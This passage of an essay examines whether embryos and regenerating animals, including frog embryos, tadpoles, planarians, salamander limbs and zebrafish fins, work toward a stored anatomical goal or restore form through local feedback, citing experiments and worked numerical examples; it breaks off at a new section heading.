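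De Robertis and Colozza (2013), in *Development*, describe the experiments behind the model. Half of the Chordin injected into an embryo disappeared within 30 minutes, but it lasted longer if the experimenters also supplied Sizzled. Tagged Chordin broke down faster in back halves than in embryos that still had their bellies. Inomata and colleagues also blocked the formation of the organizer, which left a strong BMP signal everywhere, and then had a few cells on one side make Chordin. This restored a back-to-belly pattern. Noggin, another protein that blocks BMP, pushed the embryo more evenly towards back tissue.

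The belly edge also needs BMP-like signal. Ben-Zvi, Shilo and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos*, had proposed a model in which much of this signal comes from the back. Cells there make ADMP, a protein that acts like BMP, and they make more of it when the BMP signal is low. Chordin binds ADMP and carries it towards the belly side, where Tolloid cuts the Chordin and releases the ADMP. The rising BMP signal then switches off the genes for both ADMP and Chordin, which stops the process.

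Removing a component tests whether the feedback matters. De Robertis and Colozza report that back halves without ADMP can no longer regulate to form a well-proportioned embryo. Inomata and colleagues found that normal proportions also require Sizzled. Uncut embryos need Sizzled too. They develop too much belly tissue without it, just as they do without Chordin, so the process that repairs the pattern is largely the same one that forms it.

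Researchers disagree somewhat about which protein contributes most to scaling. In *Scaling of dorsal-ventral patterning in the Xenopus laevis embryo*, Ben-Zvi's group treats the two models as versions of one mechanism, with Sizzled as the protein that extends the gradient in the model of Inomata and colleagues. De Robertis and Colozza think that Inomata and colleagues gave too little weight to ADMP. Evidence from zebrafish also counts against the idea that Chordin carries BMP in all embryos. Pomreinke, Soh and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of BMP signaling and distribution during zebrafish dorsal-ventral patterning*, found that Chordin did not change how one zebrafish BMP spread. Yet Huang and Umulis (2019), in *Scale invariance of BMP signaling gradients in zebrafish*, found that the fish's BMP gradient still scales in embryos whose perimeter has been reduced by up to 30%, so frogs and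 zebrafish evidently can scale their gradients with somewhat different chemistry.

### Does the embryo measure its size?

Rescaling seems to require some quantity that changes with the embryo's size. Timoshina and Zaraisky report a mathematical proof of this for closed systems, in which substances spread and react but none enter or leave. Suppose an embryo of half the length had the same concentration of every substance at each relative position, such as a quarter of the way from back to belly. All the gradients would be twice as steep, and diffusion would change local concentrations four times as fast. Production and destruction depend only on local concentrations, so they would continue at their old rates. Diffusion would no longer balance them, and the pattern would change. At least one concentration must therefore differ between the large embryo and the small one.

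In the frog, Sizzled is one such substance. Another is Mmp3, an enzyme that cuts Tolloid, which cells make at about the same level from back to belly. In half-sized frog embryos, the activity of the Mmp3 gene falls more than tenfold. Tolloid then becomes more active and the Chordin gradient shortens. Unlike the gene for Sizzled, the gene for Mmp3 does not respond to BMP, so its activity depends on size in some other way that nobody has identified. Timoshina and Zaraisky suggest that cells might respond to a substance that forms throughout the embryo and escapes through its surface. A small embryo would lose a larger share of this substance because it has more surface for its volume. Another suggestion is that cells respond to the greater tension in the more tightly curved tissue of a smaller embryo.

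When experimenters disabled the gene for Mmp3, the regions that form the nervous system and the muscle segments shrank, as they do in half-sized embryos. This resembles placing a lamp beside a thermostat, so that it registers the wrong temperature for the room. The embryo is full-sized, but one of its indicators of size has the value for a small embryo, and the tissues develop to match that value. The result isn't conclusive, since disabling a gene can shrink a tissue for many reasons. A better test would be to add Mmp3 to a half-sized embryo and see whether those regions become too large for it.

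The frog embryo therefore probably has something like a sensor for size, and the chemistry converts size into the length of a gradient. None of the known components registers how far the embryo's shape is from a tadpole's. The same chemistry is also useful in intact embryos, because eggs from a single clutch can differ in diameter by up to 38%, which is more than a twofold difference in volume.

### Fused embryos and oversized cells

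Fusing two embryos instead doubles the usual number of cells. Driesch found that two sea urchin embryos could merge into one large larva with normal proportions. In 1961 the Polish embryologist Andrzej Tarkowski pressed pairs of eight-cell mouse embryos together and placed them in foster mothers, which gave birth to pups of normal size. Later studies found that such embryos come down to normal size soon after they implant in the womb. By the fusion test described earlier, sea urchins restore only their proportions, while mice also restore roughly their normal total size.

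Gerhard Fankhauser, a biologist at Princeton, changed the size of the cells instead. In the 1930s and 1940s he exposed newly fertilised newt eggs to cold or heat, so that some kept chromosomes they would normally have expelled. Some of the larvae had three, four or five sets of chromosomes instead of two. The size of a newt cell is roughly proportional to its number of chromosome sets, but the larvae were close to normal size because they had fewer cells. The kidney tubules described earlier, which keep roughly their normal width with fewer cells or even only one, came from these newts.

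*Bioelectric networks* presents the tubules as a case of top-down control, in which the anatomical outcome determines which cellular mechanism the tissue uses. The size of the larva can be explained without such control. An egg with extra chromosomes contains about as much material as any other egg, so if it makes bigger cells it has to make fewer of them. The width of the tubule is harder to explain. Something must set it independently of the number of cells, but that could be fluid pressure in the channel or a signal that spreads a certain distance. Fankhauser mainly compared finished anatomy and didn't disturb tubules as they formed, so his results can't show whether the width was stored or set by one of these other mechanisms. The compensation was also incomplete. In 1955 he and his colleagues reported that newt larvae with three sets of chromosomes, whose brains had fewer and larger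 cells, learned a maze more slowly.

### Tadpoles with misplaced facial features

The tadpoles whose eyes and mouths start out in the wrong places come from experiments that Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) describe in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, rather than moving the organs surgically. This changed the cells' voltage and acidity and led to a wide range of facial defects. They measured the positions of landmarks on the face and found that some of the defects, though not all, became smaller before metamorphosis. *Bioelectric networks* describes the organs as taking new paths of different lengths, "as needed", to reach a normal frog face.

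Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested whether tadpoles could also correct defects with other causes. They exposed embryos to ethanol, the drug thioridazine or the compound ICI 118,551, and injected others on one side with a synthetic molecule that hinders cartilage growth. They compared tadpoles at stages 45 and 49, roughly four and twelve days after fertilisation at room temperature. They took landmark measurements of 120 untreated tadpoles, 76 exposed to thioridazine, 62 injected with the molecule and 60 exposed to ethanol.

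Tadpoles that had received thioridazine improved most. The ratio of length to width in their eyes differed from normal by 0.20 on the left and 0.17 on the right at stage 45, and by 0.07 and 0.06 at stage 49, so about two-thirds of the error had gone. Their nostrils were more than 10° out of position at first and less than 3° later, which was still a statistically detectable difference. The corners of the mouth became indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles. Pinet and colleagues also stained the cartilage of the head and scored it:

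| Treatment | Cartilage defect | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | severe | over 60% | 13% |
| Injection against cartilage growth | any noticeable defect | about 80% | 43% |
| Ethanol | severe | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | severe or missing | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Among untreated tadpoles, no more than 10% had moderate or severe defects at any stage. Correction was limited in the ICI 118,551 group, where tadpoles often lacked pieces of cartilage and did not grow new ones. Tadpoles in the other groups reshaped what they already had, but the eye on the injected side stayed small, and some thioridazine tadpoles corrected one eye much better than the other.

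Staining cartilage requires dead specimens, so the tadpoles measured at stage 49 are not the ones measured at stage 45. If the worst-affected animals died in between, the percentage with abnormal cartilage would fall even if no animal's cartilage had improved. Pinet and colleagues did follow the eyes of individual tadpoles treated with thioridazine. Most of those with misshapen eyes matched untreated animals by stage 50, which deaths alone cannot explain.

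It is only partly clear how the tadpoles correct their faces. Thyroid hormone drives the remodelling of the face at metamorphosis, but a drug that stops its production did not prevent the earlier corrections. A different drug, which imitates the signalling chemical dopamine, stopped the nostrils from returning to position but did not stop the eyes from recovering their shape, so the parts of the face do not all depend on the same process. This drug also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles with normal faces, so the process it disrupts seems to maintain a face as well as correct one. Pinet and colleagues infer a mechanism that can recognise certain malformed features. However, untreated tadpoles' faces also became more alike over the same period, so ordinary growth may reduce deviations, whether a drug or chance caused them.

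Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a defect that tadpoles do not correct. They compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Tadpoles treated with thioridazine again recovered most of their normal shape, while the faces of those treated with ivermectin stayed abnormal or got worse. The two sides of Meckel's cartilage, which helps form the lower jaw, were too close together at stage 45, and this worsened in every ivermectin tadpole. Eyes that had looked normal at stage 45 were misshapen by stage 49. The jaw cartilages were present, so missing parts cannot explain all of these defects. Jones and colleagues found unusual patterns of nerves in both groups and suspect that nerves take part in the correction. Ivermectin may have removed the means of correction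 and left a target intact, but it may equally have disrupted the local signals that usually shape a face.

### Why a return to normal is not enough

Experiments that halve or rearrange embryos mostly answer two of the five questions from the previous section, those about persistence and plasticity. Many embryos recover after a disturbance and reach the same anatomy from different starts, within the limits that Hörstadius and others found. The frog experiments also give some evidence that the response depends on the size of the disturbance and that a signal carries the information. The proportion of back to belly is an end state of the whole embryo and not of any single cell, but as far as anyone has shown, each cell responds only to the conditions around it. None of these experiments gave an embryo a new end state, so they don't show whether the end state could be changed while the machinery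 stayed the same.

Levin sees such plasticity as problem-solving by the cells. But it is the experimenter who compares a recovering tadpole with a normal one, and we would need further evidence to show that the tadpole's cells make that comparison too.

Suppose a nostril starts 10° out of place and the surrounding tissue pulls it towards a point between the eye and the mouth, removing 15% of the remaining error each day. After eight days the error is 10 × 0.85⁸, or about 2.7°. The error would be the same if the cells instead stored the correct angle, compared it with the actual one and removed 15% of the difference each day. Both explanations fit the nostril positions that Pinet and colleagues measured, and measuring more tadpoles of the same kind would not show which is correct.

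Moving the eye and mouth and holding them in their new positions could test whether a nostril follows its neighbours or moves to a stored angle from the midline of the head. A nostril that follows its neighbours would settle in the wrong place, while one with a stored angle would still reach the right one. The tadpoles injected on one side come closest to this test. Between stages 45 and 49, the corner of the mouth on the untreated side moved closer to normal, while the corner on the injected side moved further away. That looks more like parts of a face pulling on one another than like each part moving to its own stored position, although the injection had also damaged the cartilage that supports the mouth.

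## Planarian flatworms regrown from small fragments

Unlike frog and sea urchin embryos, which are still developing when experimenters cut them, planarians can rebuild their bodies as adults, and from much smaller pieces. In 1898 T. H. Morgan, who had repeated Roux's frog experiment three years earlier, cut planarians into cross-sections and then into smaller and smaller fragments to see which would become worms again. The Node's *Forgotten classics* (2016) quotes his conclusion that a planarian's body is "almost as plastic as that of an undivided or dividing egg".

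### The smallest fragment

Popular accounts of planarians often repeat the figure 1/279 from this work. Nautilus reports that a fragment of that size will grow into a complete animal, and Exploratorium's *Planaria* restates this as Morgan being able to cut one worm into as many as 279 pieces.

Morgan got the number by weighing cardboard, according to *Q&A*, an introduction to planarian research. He measured a worm under the microscope and cut an enlarged copy of it from thin cardboard. He then measured each fragment of the worm and cut the matching shape from the copy. The whole copy weighed 279.5 mg, and the shape for the smallest fragment that became a complete worm weighed 1 mg.

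The weight of cardboard depends on its area, so 1/279 is the fragment's share of the worm's outline seen from above. Its share of the worm's volume may have been different. If Morgan weighed to the nearest milligram, the true share of the outline could have been anything from about 1/559 to 1/186. The figure comes from a single fragment that regenerated, so the rest of the worm would not necessarily have produced 278 more. Morgan found that pieces from in front of the eyes or from the pharynx (the feeding tube) did not regenerate. The biologist Phil Newmark explains on the Node's page that these regions lack stem cells.

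Holmes (1911), in *Minimal size reduction in planarians through successive regenerations*, looked for the smallest piece that could regrow into a complete worm. He cut a worm into 15 or 20 pieces, let them grow into small worms, cut those up, and continued until the pieces no longer became complete. Near the limit, many pieces lived for months without replacing their missing parts. Holmes thought that tiny pieces cut directly from an adult fail partly because so much of their surface is wound. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that the cells have no goal.

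### From wound to worm

A planarian closes its wound within about an hour, as muscle contracts around the edge and skin cells spread over the gap. The skin that later covers the new growth comes from cells that had already begun to mature before the injury. Pellegrini and Reddien (2026), in *Planarian progenitor responses to injury are not specific to missing tissue identity*, note that a skin cell takes at least six days to mature, yet a worm regrows a skin-covered head within a week. They labelled dividing cells at different times and examined the new growth five days after the cut. The skin on the underside of the new growth contained cells labelled two or four days before the cut, but none labelled two days after it.

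The wound has to produce either a head or a tail. Morgan suspected that this depends on the amount of a substance that varies gradually along the body, but *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* argues that a gradient alone is not enough. When a worm is cut across the middle, the cells on either side of the cut have almost the same amount of any such substance, because they were neighbours a moment earlier. Yet those on the front piece make a tail, and those on the rear piece make a head.

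The cells' response must therefore depend on which way the wound faces. *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle and regulate injury-induced genes* (2025) describes the signals involved. Muscle cells at any wound switch on a gene called *wnt1*, whose protein acts through another protein, beta-catenin, to suppress head growth and promote tail growth. At forward-facing wounds, muscle cells also switch on *notum*, whose protein blocks Wnt signals, so a head can form.

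This leaves open why muscle switches on *notum* mainly at wounds that face forwards. Part of the answer seems to involve microtubules, the protein tubes along which cells transport material. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* (2025) reports that microtubules and a gene called *egal-1* help to switch on *notum* at the correct wounds, but describes the core mechanism as unresolved. The process can go wrong even without genetic interference, and small fragments of some species occasionally grow two heads or two tails.

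In 2008 several laboratories silenced the gene for beta-catenin using RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA given to the worms blocks a chosen gene. *Two FGFRL-Wnt circuits organize the planarian anteroposterior axis* describes how worms without working Wnt signals grow heads in place of tails, leaving them with two heads facing in opposite directions. Even uncut worms sprout heads around their edges as new cells replace old ones. These results show that beta-catenin is necessary for a tail. But because the experimenters had disabled part of the signaling system, they don't show that an intact system can take on a new end state.

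The new head or tail consists mostly of descendants of neoblasts, the only planarian cells that divide apart from reproductive cells. Neoblasts throughout the body divide faster about six hours after any wound. If the worm has lost a substantial amount of tissue, division peaks again near the wound at about 48 hours. Some of the resulting cells stop dividing and become progenitors, which migrate and mature into particular tissues. Many of these progenitors form the blastema at the wound. Cells elsewhere in the body die at a higher rate for a while, and the old tissue gradually takes on the proportions of a smaller worm.

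High doses of radiation kill neoblasts. An irradiated planarian can't regenerate, and it dies within weeks because nothing replaces its worn-out cells. In 2011 Daniel Wagner, Irving Wang and Peter Reddien transplanted a single neoblast into the tail of such a worm. *An entire flatworm regenerated from a single adult cell* (Yong, 2011) describes how the cell divided and its descendants rebuilt the dying animal's tissues. Rescued worms can regenerate again, and *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* reports that a transplanted neoblast can produce gonads in a host from an asexual strain. One neoblast can evidently supply every kind of cell. The host still had the layout of a worm, however, so the neoblast did not have to supply that.

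### Position signals from muscle

Witchley and colleagues (2013), in *Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration*, distinguish the neoblasts' potential to regenerate from the information that guides regeneration, much of which they traced to muscle. Muscle cells in each region of the body wall switch on a particular combination of genes for signalling proteins, so the signals around a neoblast depend on where it is. The Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences' *Patterns and Regeneration* gives an example. Neoblasts are as common in the tail as in the head, but they make eyes only in the head. Neoblasts in a severed tail start making eyes as the tail regrows a head.

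The pattern of signals must itself change after a cut, and it can change before the missing parts exist. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* (Hill and Petersen, 2018) cites earlier work on head fragments without neoblasts. These fragments could not make a new trunk, but they still changed where they switched on two of the genes that pattern the trunk and tail. A fragment can therefore, for a while, have signals suited to a complete small worm but the anatomy of a severed head. This is closer than anything in the frog embryo to a state that represents the finished anatomy separately from the present one.

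But a fragment could restore such a pattern without copying a stored plan. Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues (2017), in *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis*, found a gradient of Wnt signalling that is highest at the tail and maintains itself by feedback. The systems that pattern the head and the tail also inhibit each other. These interactions could restore the pattern in a fragment because the pattern is an attractor, a state the system tends to return to. Stability also depends on particular genes. *Nuclear receptor NR4A is required for patterning at the ends* reports that silencing the gene *nr4a* prevents the anatomy from ever settling into a stable pattern.

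Neoblasts begin to form eye progenitors in a broad region extending well behind the eyes, and the progenitors then have to reach the right place before they mature. *map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians* (2026) shows that without the gene *map3k1*, eye progenitors mature along their route, leaving eyes and single eye cells scattered through the body. Pharynx cells also appear in the wrong places, and the worms eventually develop teratomas, which are tumours of jumbled tissue. *map3k1 suppresses terminal differentiation of migratory eye progenitors in planarian regeneration* (2025) likewise found that the gene keeps these cells from maturing too early. Position therefore loosely constrains which fate a neoblast takes on and more tightly constrains when its descendants mature.

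Scimone, Canales and colleagues found in *Single-cell transcriptomics and RNAi screening define a hierarchical program* (2026) that progenitors, once in place, build an eye through a sequence of steps, each controlled by particular genes. No step they describe requires a cell to detect how many eyes the worm has.

### Growing and shrinking in proportion

Planarians also change size without injury, growing when they are well fed and shrinking when they starve. Their length can vary up to 40-fold and their number of cells up to 800-fold. Holmes cites Eugene Schultz's finding that starvation could reduce a planarian to a tenth or a twelfth of its original size. The worm stays alive and keeps roughly the same form throughout.

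This is possible because planarian cells constantly die and neoblasts constantly replace them. After a meal, neoblasts produce more cells than the worm loses, and during starvation they produce fewer. In the simplest case, the number of cells at which an organ settles is

N = a × L

where a is the number of new cells that join the organ each day and L is the average lifetime of a cell in days. Suppose 10 cells a day join an eye and live for 20 days on average. The eye settles at 200 cells. If 1,000 cells a day join the brain and live for 50 days, it settles at 50,000. When starvation halves both supplies, the eye shrinks towards 100 cells and the brain towards 25,000, so the brain still ends up with 250 times as many cells as the eye, although no part of the worm has measured that ratio.

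Real organs may not all respond equally to hunger, and an organ whose cells die sooner would shrink first. The organs must also stay in the right places, so the regions of muscle producing each signal must grow and shrink with the body. How they do this over such a large range of sizes is still an open question.

### Extra eyes that persist

A severed head regrows into a small worm, and its eyes start out in the wrong place for that smaller body. The position signals shift within days, but the old eyes take weeks to reach their new place. Kutay Deniz Atabay, Peter Reddien and colleagues used this mismatch to find out what determines where progenitors go. MIT News' *A blueprint for regeneration* describes their experiments, which appeared in *Science* in 2018. When they removed one eye from a severed head on the day of the cut, a new eye formed level with the remaining one. When they waited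 three days, the new eye formed closer to the tip of the head.

MIT News takes the level eyes as a sign that existing anatomy prevails when it conflicts with position signals. That experiment is weak evidence, since the signals had presumably hardly moved on the first day. Hill and Petersen provide better evidence. Four days after cutting off a head, they removed one eye completely in some fragments and only damaged it in others. The removed eyes grew back further forward, in the right position relative to the brain, while the damaged eyes recovered where they were. The remains of an eye could evidently still take in progenitors, even though a new eye would have formed further forward. The old eye can thus delay the return to normal proportions.

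Atabay and colleagues used the same principle to make worms with extra eyes. When they cut off the side of a worm as well as its head, some progenitors were too far from the old eyes to join them and formed a third eye. The same surgery on a three-eyed worm produced five eyes. All the eyes connected to the brain and made the worm avoid light. Atabay's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of self-organization in planarian regeneration*, reports that the extra eyes lasted for the rest of the animals' lives. These were ordinary worms altered only by surgery, so a disabled gene cannot explain why they failed to return to two eyes.

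Hill and Petersen produced extra eyes by silencing genes, and this let them ask whether a worm makes an eye and keeps an eye in the same way. Silencing *notum* shifted the head's pattern forwards, and 129 of 143 uncut worms grew a second pair of eyes in front of the first. Silencing two genes that restrict the head, *wnt11-6* and *fzd5/8-4*, instead produced a second pair behind the first. Hill and Petersen then cut out single eyes from both kinds of worm:

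| Genes silenced | Eye removed | Grew back |
|---|---|---|
| *notum* | new eye, in front | 40 of 40 |
| *notum* | original eye, behind | 1 of 38 |
| *wnt11-6* and *fzd5/8-4* | new eye, behind | 7 of 10 |
| *wnt11-6* and *fzd5/8-4* | original eye, in front | 0 of 11 |

In both cases the worm could regrow eyes at the new site but had almost entirely lost the ability to regrow them at the old one. The wound at the old site switched on the usual early genes, and eye progenitors were nearby, so neither a faulty wound response nor a shortage of progenitors explains the difference.

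The original eyes nevertheless persisted. Hill and Petersen followed four-eyed *notum* worms for 200 days, more than three times the roughly 60 days a planarian takes to replace all the cells of an eye. To test whether the old eyes were still being renewed, they silenced *ovo*, a gene that eye progenitors need, and both pairs disappeared within 60 days. They also labelled newly made cells and found them in both pairs. The position signals had moved the place where the worm could make a new eye, but an existing eye could survive outside that place as long as progenitors reached it.

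The eyes competed for these progenitors. Four-eyed worms had about as many eye cells in total as two-eyed worms, so each eye was smaller. When Hill and Petersen removed one of the old eyes, the front eye on the same side grew larger than the front eye on the other side. The formula for organ size predicts both results if the eyes share a fixed supply of cells. The worm did not produce extra progenitors to bring all four eyes to full size, which we might expect it to do if it had a stored size for each eye.

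Worms could also maintain a pharynx in a place where they were less able to regenerate it. Silencing two other genes gave worms a second pharynx further back. The new pharynx regrew almost normally after removal, while the original regrew much less often, although both had been taking in new cells. By contrast, silencing *nou darake* produced extra eyes further back, but only the original eyes regrew, so extra organs don't always mean that the site of regeneration has moved.

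Extra eyes can also appear in unaltered worms that have to regrow most of their bodies. Three of 20 fragments from the very front of the head grew a second pair of eyes. Hill and Petersen also mention earlier reports of extra eyes that arise by mistake during asexual reproduction and cannot regenerate.

These results are strong evidence against a stored goal of exactly two eyes in their normal places. The worms apparently could have reached that goal, because the cells of an extra eye die within about two months anyway and the worm would only have to stop replacing them. The results also count against a goal that had changed to four eyes. With that goal, the original eyes of the *notum* worms should have grown back after Hill and Petersen removed them, but 37 of 38 did not.

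Perhaps the group of cells has a more modest goal that is consistent with this evidence, such as building a head that can see, whether or not it has extra eyes. As with xenobots, anyone who proposes this must first say which anatomy would count as a failure.

### New cells for organs that nobody removed

LoCascio, Lapan and Reddien (2017), in *Eye absence does not regulate planarian stem cells during eye regeneration*, found that removing a planarian's eye did not make neoblasts produce more eye progenitors. We might expect an increase if the animal compared its body with a target. The missing eye grows back because the usual supply of progenitors continues to arrive. Cutting off the head did increase their production, but LoCascio and colleagues concluded that the loss of an eye was neither sufficient nor necessary for the increase.

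Pellegrini and Reddien extended the test to other organs. They injured worms near the brain without removing brain cells, labelled dividing cells for 16 hours starting on the second day, and later counted the labelled cells in the brain. A wound in the side of the body, a cut near the brain, the loss of the tip of the head and removal of the pharynx each led to more new cells in the brain, even though it had lost none.

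These injuries might have damaged nerve fibres from the brain, in which case the brain did need repair. Pellegrini and Reddien therefore cut into the brain itself, which severed many fibres but caused less cell division in the region where brain progenitors form. The number of new brain cells did not rise significantly, so it apparently depended on how much the neoblasts divided in that region.

They call this the bystander effect, because organs near a wound receive extra cells whether they need them or not. The effect also occurred in the nerve cords and the pharynx, though two types of neuron in the middle of the brain showed no increase. Injury also increased the production of skin cells, but the extra cells appeared all over the body and only after about 16 days, long after the wound had healed.

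Pellegrini and Reddien conclude that a planarian can replace roughly the right tissues without identifying what it has lost. A wound makes neoblasts divide faster, local position signals determine what their descendants become, and ordinary turnover later corrects any surplus. Otherwise, the animal would need a separate way to detect the loss of each of more than 125 cell types. They allow that some organs may also have such detection, since their results do not rule it out and, in earlier experiments, removing the pharynx seemed to increase pharynx progenitors specifically.

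*What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a 2026 review, describes the process differently, stating that planarian eyes regrow from neoblasts that "sense missing tissue identity". This account of the eye is hard to reconcile with the experiments of LoCascio and colleagues, who removed the eye and saw no such response.

### What cutting shows about a goal

An ordinary amputation both removes part of the body and creates a wound, so researchers can't tell from the regrowth whether the cells responded to the loss or to the injury. They have separated the two by removing an eye with very little damage and by wounding worms without removing any of the brain.

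To find out whether an organ is under feedback control, one has to measure its supply of new cells, because even careful measurements of regrowth cannot show this. Suppose an eye receives 10 cells a day and loses 5% of its cells each day (an average lifetime of 20 days). It grows by 10 cells a day when it starts to form, by 5 a day at 100 cells, and not at all at 200. Its growth is always 5% of the gap between its present size and 200 cells, exactly as if something were measuring that gap. Yet the supply never changes, and the number 200 is not stored anywhere. LoCascio and colleagues found that the supply to the planarian eye also stays the same.

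The position signals are a better place to look for a goal. They pass a version of the lamp test for a thermostat, because altering them makes a worm that already has two good eyes build two more. They also change after a cut to suit the body that will form. But a fragment would regrow one head and one tail after every cut whether it stored a body plan or its signals settled into the same pattern through feedback. Distinguishing these explanations requires the test described earlier, a brief treatment followed by another cut. Experimenters have carried out this test on two-headed worms.

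## How regeneration stops

A salamander's limb seems to offer better evidence for a stored goal than a planarian's head does. A limb cut at the shoulder, elbow or wrist regrows the missing part and then stops growing. Levin often argues that because cells that have multiplied for weeks stop when the limb is complete, the tissue must somehow detect that it is complete.

This argument suggests a comparator, which works like a thermostat and ends growth when the limb matches a stored description of its finished form. Growth could also end when neighbouring cells no longer differ too much, when a supply of growth-promoting tissue runs out, or when the organ is again doing enough work for the body. Any of these rules can end growth at the right point after an ordinary cut, but they differ in where growth should end when an experimenter does something unusual.

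### Neighbours that must match

In 1976 Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant proposed a rule for regeneration that doesn't require a description of the limb. In their model every cell has a position value, or address, that it keeps into adulthood. One part of the address gives the cell's place around the limb, like an hour on a clock face, and the other gives its distance from the base. When a wound or a graft brings together cells whose addresses are not adjacent, they divide, and the new cells take on the missing values. Around the limb they fill the gap by the shorter route, so cells at 3 and 6 o'clock produce cells at 4 and 5. Growth ends when every cell has neighbours with adjacent addresses.

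Suppose the values along a limb run from 1 at the shoulder to 10 at the fingertips, and someone cuts the limb at 4. In a simplified version of the model, the tip of the new growth soon takes on the value 10. Cells at 4 now touch cells at 10, and growth fills in 5 to 9. After a cut at 8, growth fills in only 9. The limb ends up whole in both cases, although each cell responds only to its neighbors.

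Horst Bohn, and later French, tested this kind of rule on cockroaches, which regrow parts of their legs when they moult. When they cut the middle out of a leg segment and joined the ends, the middle grew back, as both the mismatch rule and a comparator would predict. A different graft made the segment too long. Suppose a stump with values 1 to 8 receives a piece with values 3 to 10. The segment is now 16 units long instead of 10, so a comparator should prevent further growth. But cells at 8 now touch cells at 3, so the mismatch rule predicts four more units in reverse order (7, 6, 5, 4), for a total of 20. The cockroaches' segments did grow longer, and the bristles on the new part pointed backwards.

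Salamanders follow the rule less consistently. If an experimenter grafts a left blastema onto a right stump, extra limbs often sprout where the clock values clash most, which takes the anatomy further from normal. But an upper-arm blastema grafted onto a wrist stump grows into another upper arm, forearm and hand, and the animal keeps the extra segments instead of filling in the gap backwards as the cockroach leg does. Neither the simple mismatch rule nor a comparator for the whole limb explains this result, but a comparator confined to the grafted blastema would fit.

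### A supply that runs out

The tail fin of a zebrafish has 16 to 18 bony rays, which regrow within three to four weeks of a cut. Rays cut near the base grow faster than rays cut near the tip, so they all regain their old length at about the same time. It looks as if the growth rate depends on how much of the ray is still missing.

Stewart, Yette and colleagues (2019), in *Skeletal geometry and niche transitions restore organ size and shape*, explain it without any measurement of that distance. The rays are tapering cylinders with loose tissue inside. After a cut, some of this tissue turns into a "niche" that produces Wnt signals and maintains the supply of cells that build the fin. The niche steadily dissipates, and growth stops when it is gone. A cut near the base exposes a thicker part of the ray, which holds more tissue and so forms a larger niche. *Regrowth of zebrafish caudal fin regeneration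 is determined by the amputated length* gives this account some support. It reports that rays losing the same length regrow at the same rate for the same time. Rays cut at the same level can lose different lengths, so cells at that level do not all share the same memory of how much to grow.

A supply of this kind can produce exactly the same growth as a comparator, although only the comparator contains the final length. Suppose someone cuts a 6 mm ray to either 2 mm or 5 mm. With a comparator, the ray grows each day by 20% of the difference between its current length and 6 mm. With a supply that runs down, the stump forms 100 niche cells for every millimetre lost, 20% of the remaining niche cells disappear each day, and each produces 0.01 mm of growth as it disappears. On the first day after the cut to 2 mm, the ray with the comparator grows by 20% of 4 mm, while the ray with the supply loses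 80 of its 400 niche cells. Both grow by 0.8 mm that day and 0.64 mm the next. After the cut to 5 mm, both grow by 0.2 mm and then 0.16 mm. Every ray ends at 6 mm.

To separate the rules, the experimenter can change the growth rate for the first three days and then leave the fin alone.

| Treatment for three days | Comparator, either cut | Run-down, cut to 2 mm | Run-down, cut to 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
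| None | 6.0 mm | 6.0 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Growth doubled | 6.0 mm | 8.0 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Growth blocked while the niche shrinks | 6.0 mm | 4.0 mm | 5.5 mm |

Unlike the run-down rule, the comparator makes up for the disturbance. The result in the third row depends on the niche shrinking during the block. If the block also preserves the niche, growth resumes afterwards and the ray reaches 6 mm under both rules.

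In *Compartmentalization and synergy of osteoblasts drive bone formation in the regenerating fin*, a drug blocked growth signals called Fgf from the third to the fifth day after a cut. The new growth was short at first but recovered its length within two more days. This recovery looks like evidence of a comparator, although the drug had left the Wnt-active region at the tip intact. That region grew larger during the recovery, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea that growth depends on a supply that only shrinks.

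### Long fins and interrupted drugs

Some zebrafish mutants grow very long fins. In *longfin* fish, an overactive gene produces too much of a channel that lets potassium ions through cell membranes. Stewart and colleagues attribute the long fins to a broken niche "countdown timer". Other long-finned fish have a mutation in a different potassium channel gene, *kcnk5b*. *Bioelectric Signaling Regulates Size in Zebrafish Fins* reports that transplants of these mutant cells into normal fish caused local overgrowth in 29 of 120 animals and never lengthened all the fins, so whatever stops a fin growing evidently acts within that fin.

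A higher set point and a longer-lasting supply would both produce long fins, so we can't infer from long fins alone which rule a fin follows. Daane, Lanni and colleagues (2018), in *Bioelectric-calcineurin signaling module regulates allometric growth and size of the zebrafish fin*, ran an experiment much closer to the three-day one. They used FK506, a drug that makes regenerating fins overgrow by blocking calcineurin, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from proteins. An earlier group had suggested that the drug gives cells the identity of cells nearer the fin's base, so they have more fin to build.

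Daane and colleagues cut fins to half their length and withdrew the drug after 6 or 14 days. Growth soon stopped, even in fins that had not yet regained their original length. With a working comparator, those short fins should have kept growing to full length. A leftover niche should also have kept them growing for a while, so the result fits the run-down rule only if the drug uses up the niche faster or damages it.

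They then cut the overgrown fins again, without the drug. Fins cut below their original length regrew only to that length, and fins cut beyond it did not grow at all. A comparator with an unchanged set point would produce this result, which is the best evidence for a comparator in the fin. The result also shows that the drug had not given the cells a lasting new identity. But the early stops are hard to reconcile with a comparator that works throughout regrowth. A plausible explanation for both results is that the stump sets the amount of growth soon after the cut, and nothing later checks whether the fin is the right length.

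The *kcnk5b* channel probably isn't what normally stops fin growth. Fish without it have fins of ordinary length, although a related channel could be taking over its role. The channel can still affect growth, since the drug FK506 makes fins overgrow much less in fish that lack it than in fish that have it.

### A signal that looks like an error

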